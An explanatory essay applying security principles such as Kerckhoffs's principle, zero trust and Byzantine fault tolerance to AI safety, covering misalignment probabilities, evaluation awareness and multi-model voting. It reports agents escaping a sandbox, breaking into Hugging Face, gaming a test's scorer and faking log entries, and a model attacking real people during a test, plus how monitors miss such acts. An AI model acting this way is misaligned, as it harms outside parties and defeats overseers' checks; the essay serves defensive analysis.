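Each of a million radios has its own risk of being overheard, but a million copies of one AI model share whatever goals their training produced. If there is a 1% chance that those goals are harmful, the chance that at least one copy has harmful goals is still about 1%.

Known cases are more useful to someone who writes rules for a whole industry. If each of 50 separately trained models has a 1% chance of having harmful goals, the chance that at least one has them is about 40%, provided that the models are independent. They are less independent when companies share methods and data. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, show that AI systems can do harm nobody asked for, but a harmful act does not prove a harmful goal. Even if misaligned systems were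 known to exist, this would not show how skilfully any of them would choose its actions.

The argument that adversaries respond to defences applies much better to an AI system's strategy than to its goals. If a system with harmful goals learns about a monitor, it may wait, or act in a way that the monitor does not cover. Its past rate of bad behaviour would then be a poor guide to its future rate. But installing the monitor does not change whether training gave the system harmful goals. Developers can change the goals by training the system further, perhaps using the monitor's verdicts, but no adversary chooses that change.

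An AI system may still change its behaviour when it recognises a test of its goals. Suppose that developers estimate a 10% chance that their system has harmful goals, and that a system without such goals always passes a certain test. If a system with harmful goals passes half the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 5.3%. If it usually recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 9.5%. This possibility is a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on good behaviour, but it does not justify setting the probability of harmful goals to 100%.

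Measurement raises a further problem, because testing one model many times tests its training method only once. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 tasks, the 3/*N* rule suggests that it misbehaves on fewer than about one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. But the testers have examined only one set of goals. To show that the training method produces harmful goals less than once in 1,000 runs, they would need to train about 3,000 models separately and reliably establish that none had such goals. In an experiment with small models reported in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) needed about 20,000 chip-hours per run on H100s, which are chips for AI work. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take 60 million chip-hours.

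About 30 runs would be enough for a developer who could tolerate a one-in-ten chance of harmful goals, but developers who fear a catastrophe can reasonably insist on a far smaller chance. Unlike SIFT's designers, however, they may have no provably safe design for a sufficiently capable system, so the alternative to trusting an estimate may be not to deploy the system.

Developers publish judgements of how likely their models are to be misaligned, as Anthropic did in September 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. These judgements can inform a decision about release, but tests of one model cannot reduce the estimate to one in a billion. A system that misbehaves in only one situation in a billion will almost certainly pass any feasible set of tests, and a strategic system may deliberately misbehave that rarely.

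A proof that covers every behaviour, like Lamport and colleagues', would avoid these problems. A safeguard with such a proof would protect equally against a misaligned AI system and an aligned one that made mistakes, so the designer would not need to assume harmful goals.

Even a correct proof may omit something that matters. Arbital describes a program that guards a dangerous action with a random 20-character password. The builder has proved that the program replies only "Yep" or "Nope", and keeps it in a fortress. But the program checks a guess one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. If the password consists of lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure that delay needs at most 520 different guesses (26 × 20) instead of up to 26²⁰, or about 2 × 10²⁸, though each of the 520 may need many repetitions.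 An engineer who assumes a resourceful adversary is more likely to check for such omissions, and can do so without believing that any particular system is hostile.

Some precautions are cheap enough that even a small chance of harmful goals justifies them. Suppose an AI service costs $10 million a year to run and could cause a loss of $1 billion. A monitor that adds 1% to the running cost and would certainly prevent the loss is worth buying if the yearly chance of that loss is above one in 10,000. An equally effective safeguard that made the service 100 times as expensive would add $990 million a year, and would be worth buying only if the chance were above 99%. A developer can therefore have good reason to buy the monitor but not to adopt every measure that would help against a misaligned system.

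### What an upper bound can show

Another defence of assuming misalignment is that it errs on the safe side, as Shannon said of assuming that the enemy knows the system. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system has harmful goals, *h* the probability of serious harm if it has them, and *a* the probability of serious harm if it does not. The total probability of harm is

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*a*

Setting *p* to one turns this into *h*, which exceeds the true figure by

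(1 − *p*)(*h* − *a*)

If *h* is smaller than *a*, this difference is negative, so the supposed worst case understates the risk. For example, in its first month of use, a system with harmful goals will probably behave well to gain trust, so *h* might be 0.1%. A system with good goals may still make careless mistakes, so *a* might be 0.5%. If *p* is 1%, the true risk is about 0.5%, five times the 0.1% risk from a system that certainly has harmful goals.

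Shannon's assumption does not have this problem, because an enemy who knows the system can ignore that knowledge, so having it makes the enemy no weaker. Harmful goals change what a system does, so they don't simply add to its options. To guarantee an upper bound, the analyst must also assume the system will pick the most damaging action available, which makes *h* at least as large as *a*.

Even a valid upper bound does not show which risk is greater. Suppose that a misaligned system would have a 50% chance of sabotaging a power station, that the chance of misalignment is one in 1,000, and that ordinary software errors have a 2% chance of doing the same damage. The chance of sabotage is then 0.05%, and an error is 40 times as likely. Assuming misalignment would make sabotage look 25 times as likely as an error. An operator with money for only one precaution should deal with the errors first,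 if both precautions cost the same and are equally effective.

Uncertainty can distort such comparisons in another way. Ben Garfinkel observes on the Effective Altruism Forum that people who study threats to humanity's survival tend to worry most about those that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it reasonable to give some of these threats roughly a 10% chance on first hearing of them. But this initial figure partly reflects how little anyone has yet worked out, and further analysis could change it a great deal. A worst-case figure leaves out this uncertainty, so it does not show where further analysis would help.

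### When text about hostile AI becomes training data

Assuming that AI systems are hostile could help make them so, unlike assuming that spies may be listening. People who make this assumption publish papers, blog posts and stories about it, and developers train language models on text from the internet. A model trained on many accounts of AI systems deceiving their makers may be more likely to behave similarly when it acts as an AI assistant. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

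Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The researchers varied the text about AI and produced four main versions:

- *Unfiltered*: ordinary web text, including whatever it said about AI.
- *Filtered*: the same sources without most discussion of AI or of malevolent non-human minds. The filter flagged about 9% of the main training text.
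- *More misalignment*: unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems choose harmful actions.
- *More alignment*: unfiltered text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems face the same kinds of choice and act well.

The synthetic documents took many forms, including news reports, research papers and science fiction. The team then presented the models with 4,174 scenarios and two possible actions for each. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI system's own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents for 2,671 of the scenarios, and they kept the other 1,503 to test whether the effects would generalise.

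| Version | Chose the misaligned action: scenarios with matching documents | Chose the misaligned action: other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| More misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| More alignment | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about misaligned AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% in the scenarios that the documents covered, but had no effect in the others. Both figures are close to the 50% that a model would score by answering at random. The filtered version gives stronger evidence that ordinary writing about AI influences the rate, because its rate fell in both sets of scenarios. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion along with hostile predictions, so the result does not show which kind of text was responsible.

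The models in the table had not yet gone through *post-training*, the later stage in which developers teach a model to be a useful assistant. Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on more text about alignment. But the version trained on more text about misalignment now also did better than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They also report that some misalignment did persist through post-training when they added the documents only near the end of the first stage of training.

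The experiment has other limits. The team trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the results. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The models only had to pick one of two written answers, which is much simpler than pursuing a goal over many steps. The results are evidence that text about AI can change a model's answers about what an AI assistant would do, but they do not measure how often training produces harmful goals.

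Because of this possible influence, *p* may depend on what people write about safeguards, so it may not cancel out when a designer compares them. Suppose better safeguards cut a misaligned system's chance of success from 10% to 1%. Publishing the reasoning behind them would then increase the total risk only if it made harmful goals more than ten times as likely. The rise from 45% to 51% is a factor of 1.13, though on a test that measures something different.

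Developers also have a remedy that lets them keep discussing the danger. The documents about aligned behaviour reduced the misaligned choices much more than filtering did, though they also lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Many of these documents described an AI system that considered the harmful action before rejecting it.

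## Kerckhoffs's principle and assume-breach applied to AI systems

Papers about how developers test AI models can become training data, so a new model may already have been trained on descriptions of the tests it will face. Kerckhoffs expected the enemy to learn an army's encryption method because many officers carried it through a long campaign. AI developers similarly use the same kinds of test on one model after another and publish much of what they find. Applied to AI, his principle means assuming that a model has learned how its developers test it, including the scenarios they use and how they score answers. Developers may keep this information confidential, but their conclusions about the model should hold even if it has learned those details.

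This is an assumption about what the model knows, not about its goals.

### Whether models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. The term need not imply consciousness. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), for example, claims only that a model's behaviour depends on the measurement setting.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model remarks that it is being tested, either in its answer or in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models frequently made such remarks in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* reports such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation of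 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any model that distinguishes tests from real use without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this distinction in the internal activity of six openly available models. They gave each model 16 pairs of prompts, one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator, and recorded how its internal activity differed between the two. They then used that difference to score 100 real conversations and 100 prompts from an honesty test. At the best-performing layer of each model, a random test prompt scored as more test-like than a random real one over 70% of the time, compared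 with 50% for guessing. Yet an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written answers, and the internal score barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

Real conversations and test questions also differ in topic and style, so a model might tell them apart without representing anything about tests. But when the researchers pushed the internal activity of four of the models towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often. This suggests that the internal difference is at least partly related to being in a test.

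Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that when Apollo and OpenAI removed evaluation awareness from models' reasoning, the models reliably misbehaved more. The two organisations also found that training against covert behaviour reduced it but made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' statements about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to recognise a test varies independently of its ability to act on that recognition. A developer therefore can't assume that either answer holds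 for a new model. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of one leading model because it voiced evaluation awareness too often.

None of these experiments measures a model's goals. A model with good goals can recognise a test as well as one with harmful goals can. Similarly, a driver who slows down for a speed camera may drive faster elsewhere, but this doesn't show that he wants to hit anyone.

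### When a model wrongly thinks it is in a test

In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos 5, the model attacked real people who were not part of the test. It submitted a malicious change to someone's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, it described its targets as simulated.

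Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. The more of this information they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 runs out of 25. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm.

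The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which generally makes models refrain from attacking. They left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Knowing the system never makes Shannon's enemy less dangerous, but an AI model may be more dangerous when it knows less about its situation. A model may behave better than usual when it correctly recognises a test, and may do more harm when it mistakes real people for part of one. Testers therefore have to allow for both possibilities. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing around it is real.

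### What plays the part of the key

Developers who assume that a model knows their methods need something like Kerckhoffs's key, a secret that they can quickly replace.

Test questions could play the role of the key, since developers can withhold and rewrite them. But unlike a new key, which gives an enemy no clue about itself, a new question may still look like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that this may be unavoidable, because many tests concern high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do in practice. A model given such work could reasonably suspect a test, even if the question is new.

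A random choice of which real tasks to inspect works better as a key. If the developer makes the choice after the model has finished, nothing in the task can reveal it. The model may know the odds, like the opponent in Shannon's comparison with games, and each new choice costs almost nothing. Suppose that reviewers inspect 5% of a model's tasks and recognise any misconduct they see. If the model misbehaves 59 times, the chance that they catch it at least once is

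1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

If the model misbehaves only once, the chance of catching it is 5%. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting repeated misbehaviour but a poor defence against a single irreversible act. To guard against such an act, the developer has to restrict what the model can do.

### Zero trust for one AI agent

An AI *agent* is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email or a database. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) takes security rules that companies developed for people and servers and applies them to agents. One of these rules is to "assume breach has already occurred". The threats it lists include *prompt injection*, in which text that the agent reads contains hidden instructions, and tampering with the agent's tools or memory. Resilient Cyber points out that even an agent that nobody has compromised may use a tool in ways its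 designers did not expect.

After its July incident, AISI applied the same reasoning to the model itself. Järviniemi and colleagues write that testers must build environments in which models could not cause harm "even if they attempted to". Testers can apply this standard without estimating how likely a model is to try.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. For each one, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and decides whether to return the money.

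Under least privilege, the agent can see the order in question but not the rest of the customer database, and it can send money only to the card that paid for the order. Resilient Cyber adds the principle of *least agency*, which Anthropic's framework also adopts: an agent should have only as much freedom to decide as its task requires. The shop therefore gives the agent a form with fields for the order number and the amount, instead of letting it write its own database commands. The payment service refuses any refund above £100.

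The shop also issues a new credential for each request. It works for only one order and expires after ten minutes, so someone who steals it can do little with it. If every copy of the agent shared one permanent credential, a thief could reach every order until somebody noticed the theft and changed the credential.

Finally, the payment service logs each refund and the credential used to authorise it. The agent cannot edit this log, so an investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

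The shop might lose money because a customer has hidden instructions in a message and hijacked the agent, because the agent has misread an amount, or because the agent has harmful goals. Some measures help in all of these cases, while others depend on the cause:

| Measure | Helps against a hijacked agent? | Helps against a mistaken agent? | Helps against an agent with harmful goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
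| The payment service refuses refunds above £100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each credential covers one order for ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The payment service keeps the log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A filter looks for hidden instructions in messages | Often | No | No |
| The shop explains its refund rules more clearly | No | Often | No |
| The shop tells the agent to consult staff about odd requests | Unreliably | If the agent notices | If the agent complies |

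Resilient Cyber calls a limit a *hard boundary* if other software enforces it, and a *soft boundary* if it depends on the agent's cooperation. The £100 limit is a hard boundary, and the instruction to consult staff is a soft one.

The shop can set hard boundaries without knowing why the agent might misbehave, but it has to consider every possible cause when deciding how tight to make them. A customer who hijacks the agent in one conversation can steal at most £100. If the agent misunderstands the rules or has harmful goals, every request could be affected, and the shop could lose £100,000 a day. If genuine refunds usually total about £4,000 a day, the shop could require a person's approval once the day's total reaches £6,000. Someone who planned only for hijacking might not think to add this daily limit.

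### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service and used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's systems with the help of passwords and other credentials that people had accidentally made public.

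METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out an investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a weakness in the ExploitGym test of the kind Kerckhoffs warned about. An agent proves success by producing a secret piece of data, the *flag*. ExploitGym calculated each flag from details of the task and a starting value called a seed, which still had its default value. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the method was public and nobody had changed the key. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task.

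The agents could have submitted these flags and got a perfect score. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI was not running such a check. The agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and went into Hugging Face's systems hoping to learn more about it. So the secrecy of the scoring did nothing to protect the test, and the agents' wrong guess about it gave them a reason to attack.

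METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and METR did not have time to check the results carefully. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. Neither account suggests that the agents intended to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

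METR found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, so they were not simply confused about what they were allowed to do. It also found that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents often planned how to get past automated security checks but seldom how to evade people. A few considered alerting a human, but none did.

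OpenAI traced the behaviour to several causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join in. Earlier training had also rewarded models for solutions they reached by cheating, which encouraged more cheating.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Whether the agents themselves had harmful goals depends partly on how one describes what they wanted. OpenAI intended them to seek a passing score but would have rejected the aim of deceiving the scorer. Either way, a designer could have prepared for the break-in without assuming that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face, because an agent that persistently pursues a score and has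 a route to other people's computers can do serious harm.

Limits on access also worked before anyone had determined the agents' motives. On 13 July, Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, although many others had already stopped for unknown reasons. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until a week later. One of the agents assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

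Other precautions had failed earlier. Many of OpenAI's workloads shared one credential for the internal service, and in June agents had used it to gain administrator rights. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run but advised that they did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

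The agents also tried to falsify the records. METR found fake entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These all appeared to be small trials, and METR warned that it could have missed more skilful fakes. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. Both accounts support keeping a separate record that the agent cannot access.

### What the developers changed

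OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face. After the attack, it announced a new design for its research systems that assumes any workload, service or machine could be compromised. High-risk code must run inside an isolated virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. If one layer fails, the other should still contain the agent.

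OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' chains of thought, and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning sign. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have detected the agents' activity more than a day before they got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because these agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.

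Monitoring is less effective when a model's reasoning makes a harmful act look acceptable. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident because the model had given invalid justifications for it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, the models that carried out attacks mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Anthropic worked with AISI on the later incident, gave some of its researchers access to unredacted transcripts and published a separate analysis.

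OpenAI is also changing its training to reward honesty more and give models fewer opportunities to benefit from cheating. These changes are meant to make a model less likely to attempt such an attack, while the network controls are meant to stop it if it tries.

### What the restrictions cost

An agent is useful because it can act without asking, so every restriction makes it less useful. If staff at the online shop had to approve all 1,000 refunds, at three minutes each, they would need 50 hours a day, and the shop might as well do without the agent. If they approved only requests for more than £100, which make up 2% of the total, they would need one hour a day, but the shop would have to rely on its daily limit to contain losses from the rest.

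OpenAI says that its earlier controls "balanced security and utility" according to its understanding of the threat at the time. Some research tasks needed web pages or software packages, so the company left agents ways to get them. It had also switched off some safeguards to test how capable the models were without them.

Some measures that take little effort seem to help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But these measures are partly soft boundaries, and OpenAI runs tests at a very large scale. If 1% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack, a hundredfold reduction still leaves two that do. In July, one agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and posted them where all the others could use them.

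Restrictions can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to contain. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a way to complete the task and eventually tried to break through the internal service. OpenAI found that models probed their surroundings most when the tools they expected were missing or broken. A developer who restricts an agent therefore needs to check that it can still do its task and give it a way to report when it can't. In the July incident, one agent considered notifying someone about a security breach but concluded that it had no user to tell.

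## Byzantine fault tolerance applied to groups of AI models

The limits on the online shop's agent cap how much money it can send, but it could still refund an order that doesn't qualify. A developer can try to prevent such mistakes by asking several models and acting only when enough of them agree. In 2025, John deVadoss of a blockchain industry body and Matthias Artzt of Deutsche Bank proposed running such a group as a Byzantine fault-tolerant system.

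### The proposal

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes replicating the component that makes the decision. Several models receive the same input, run in isolation, and each propose an action. To tolerate *f* faulty models, the system needs 3*f* + 1 models in total, so it needs four to tolerate one fault. Any harmful output counts as a fault, whether it comes from a bug, an attacker or a model that deceives its developers. The proposal therefore rules out crash-tolerant protocols such as Raft.

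The simplest way to combine the answers is to have a separate program take the majority. In a more elaborate version, the models exchange messages using Castro and Liskov's protocol, and the system acts only when 2*f* + 1 models (three out of four when *f* = 1) support the same action. A supervising program can restart a model that the others keep outvoting.

The proposal covers self-driving cars, chat assistants and swarms of drones, but deVadoss and Artzt report no experiments with any of them. In their car example, five modules examine an object on the road. Four identify it as a plastic bag, and one identifies it as a person and votes to brake. The car follows the majority and keeps going. This result is questionable because running over a person is far worse than braking for a bag. If any single module could make the car brake, the car would overlook fewer people, but one faulty module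 could stop it at any time. To choose between these rules, a designer has to weigh how likely and how serious each mistake is.

### Four models, one of them faulty

Suppose a power company uses models A, B, C and D to decide whether to disconnect an overheating line. The right answer is to disconnect it, and D is faulty.

1. A is the leader for this decision and proposes "disconnect" to the others.
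2. Each model compares the proposal with its own assessment and tells the others whether it supports it. A, B and C do. D may object, or tell different models different things.
3. A, B and C each see that three models support the proposal, and announce that they are ready to commit to it. Once three models have done so, the company's equipment disconnects the line.

D cannot block the decision, because the other three are enough to approve it. If D is the leader, it can propose "disconnect" to some models and "stay connected" to others, but it cannot get both approved. Any two groups of three chosen from the four models share at least two members. At most one of those is faulty, so a working model would have to support both proposals, which the protocol forbids. If D proposes nothing useful, the others replace it as leader.

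Three models would be enough to outvote a faulty one among them if the company trusted a separate program to count the votes. The fourth model removes the need for that trust. But a vote counter is simple enough to test thoroughly, so a company that already has to trust the equipment that disconnects the line may reasonably prefer to build the counter into that equipment.

The protocol ensures that the working models reach the same decision, but whether that decision is good depends on their judgement. A model can sign its messages, reply on time and tell every other model the same thing, yet still approve a bad action. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) is named after this failure, with "honest" meaning only that a model follows the protocol. The theorem guarantees a good decision only if models that make such mistakes count as faulty and fewer than a third of the group make them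 at once.

### When models fail together

Suppose each of the four models fails on 1% of decisions, independently of the others. The chance that two or more fail on the same decision, so that the guarantee no longer applies, is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. If the models always fail together, it is 1 in 100, the same as for a single model, and the company has paid for three extra models without gaining any protection.

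A small amount of shared failure can remove much of the benefit of using several models. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that affects all four at once, and the rest are independent, the chance that at least two fail together rises to about 15 in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for 10 of those 15. Using seven models, which can tolerate two faults, lowers the total to just over 10 in 10,000, but adding more models cannot bring it below 10. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a related mathematical model, in which each language model's errors depend partly on a factor shared by the whole group and partly on a factor specific to that model.

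Copies of one model share the same goals, so a developer who assumes that the model is misaligned is assuming that all four members are traitors, while the theorem allows only one. Voting among copies can still correct a random error in one copy or override a copy that an attacker has taken over.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, proposed in 1978, separate people write several versions of a program, and a vote among the versions' outputs decides each result. The method remained rare outside safety-critical systems because every version costs about as much as the first. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

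The method relies on separately written programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

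Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed. A shared university did not explain this, since one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed.

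About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds numbers. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had limited their original conclusion to one small program, and had allowed that a group of versions might still be reliable enough, though less reliable than a calculation assuming independence would predict.

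### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models, which a developer would naturally choose for the group, agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

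How often models fail on the same question is a separate matter. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that *k* models are worth:

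*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The result stays below 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many models the panel includes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because many of the questions were ambiguous and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

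Other studies have found similar limits. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) drew on the same collection of questions and found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

If the power company's models were as strongly correlated as Kohli's, the earlier calculation would be far too optimistic. Once one model had failed, the chance that a particular other model had failed too would be

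0.01 + 0.391 × 0.99 ≈ 0.40

instead of 0.01. Two or more of the four would then fail together on at least 40 decisions in 10,000, not 6. But Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of the questions, and rare, dangerous failures may be more or less correlated than common ones.

### Seven hundred of 1,200 agents

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in the July 2026 incident, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack on Hugging Face. A Byzantine fault-tolerant group of 1,200 can withstand at most 399 faulty members. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined the attack.

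This illustrates how widely a fault can spread among agents from one developer, but it was not a test of a voting protocol. Nobody asked the agents to judge independently whether to attack, and a single agent could begin the attack without a quorum. The agents also influenced one another, and hundreds switched to the attack after one posted a method that worked. The 1,200 were not a representative sample either. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and mostly those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and came across the board. The 58% therefore doesn't estimate what share of a voting group would approve a harmful action.

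A voting system can avoid some of this influence by collecting each model's answer before showing it the others' answers. Discussion can spread a mistake through a group, and *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some small models reached confident agreement on false claims after talking to each other. This is a reason for caution about training models to recognise when they disagree and defer to the majority, which deVadoss and Artzt suggest as a research direction.

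### Work with more than one right answer

The Byzantine generals had only two possible orders, so they could count the votes for each. Four models asked to write a program may produce four different correct programs, which leaves no majority. In one of the proposal's quick checks, each model sends a hash of its output, and the system accepts the output immediately if all the hashes match. With written text, a single extra comma in one output would change its hash and prevent a match.

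Even numerical programs have this problem. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in different orders got slightly different results, which made it look as though some had failed. Knight and Leveson prevented this by giving all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

One remedy is for the models to vote on a short list of actions, such as "disconnect" or "stay connected". This suits the power company but would not help much with writing a program. Another is for one model to propose an answer and the others to approve or reject it. The votes are easy to count, but a flaw that enough reviewers overlook will get through. Having each model answer separately and looking for similar answers is not much safer. Kohli cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that models gave very similar responses to open-ended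 tasks, even across model families.

He and Yu distinguish between two risks in having models review a proposal: too many may approve the same bad action, or too few may approve a good one. Suppose that, in a group of ten, one model may behave arbitrarily and up to five others may make the same mistake. Six models could then approve a bad action, so the system must require at least seven approvals. But it will then reject a good action whenever four models object, abstain or reply too late. He and Yu propose using tests to estimate how many models may make the same mistake, since the theorem does not supply that number. This design, too, therefore depends on a judgement of how likely the models are to fail together.

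### Different developers and ordinary software

The standard remedy for shared faults is to make the group more varied. deVadoss and Artzt recommend models that differ in design, training data and supplier. They cite the Space Shuttle, which carried a fifth computer with separately written software in case a bug affected all four main computers.

Using different model families makes the errors less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured the errors of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. The correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By Kohli's formula, four judges from one family would count as about 1.5 independent votes, and four from different families as about 2.0.

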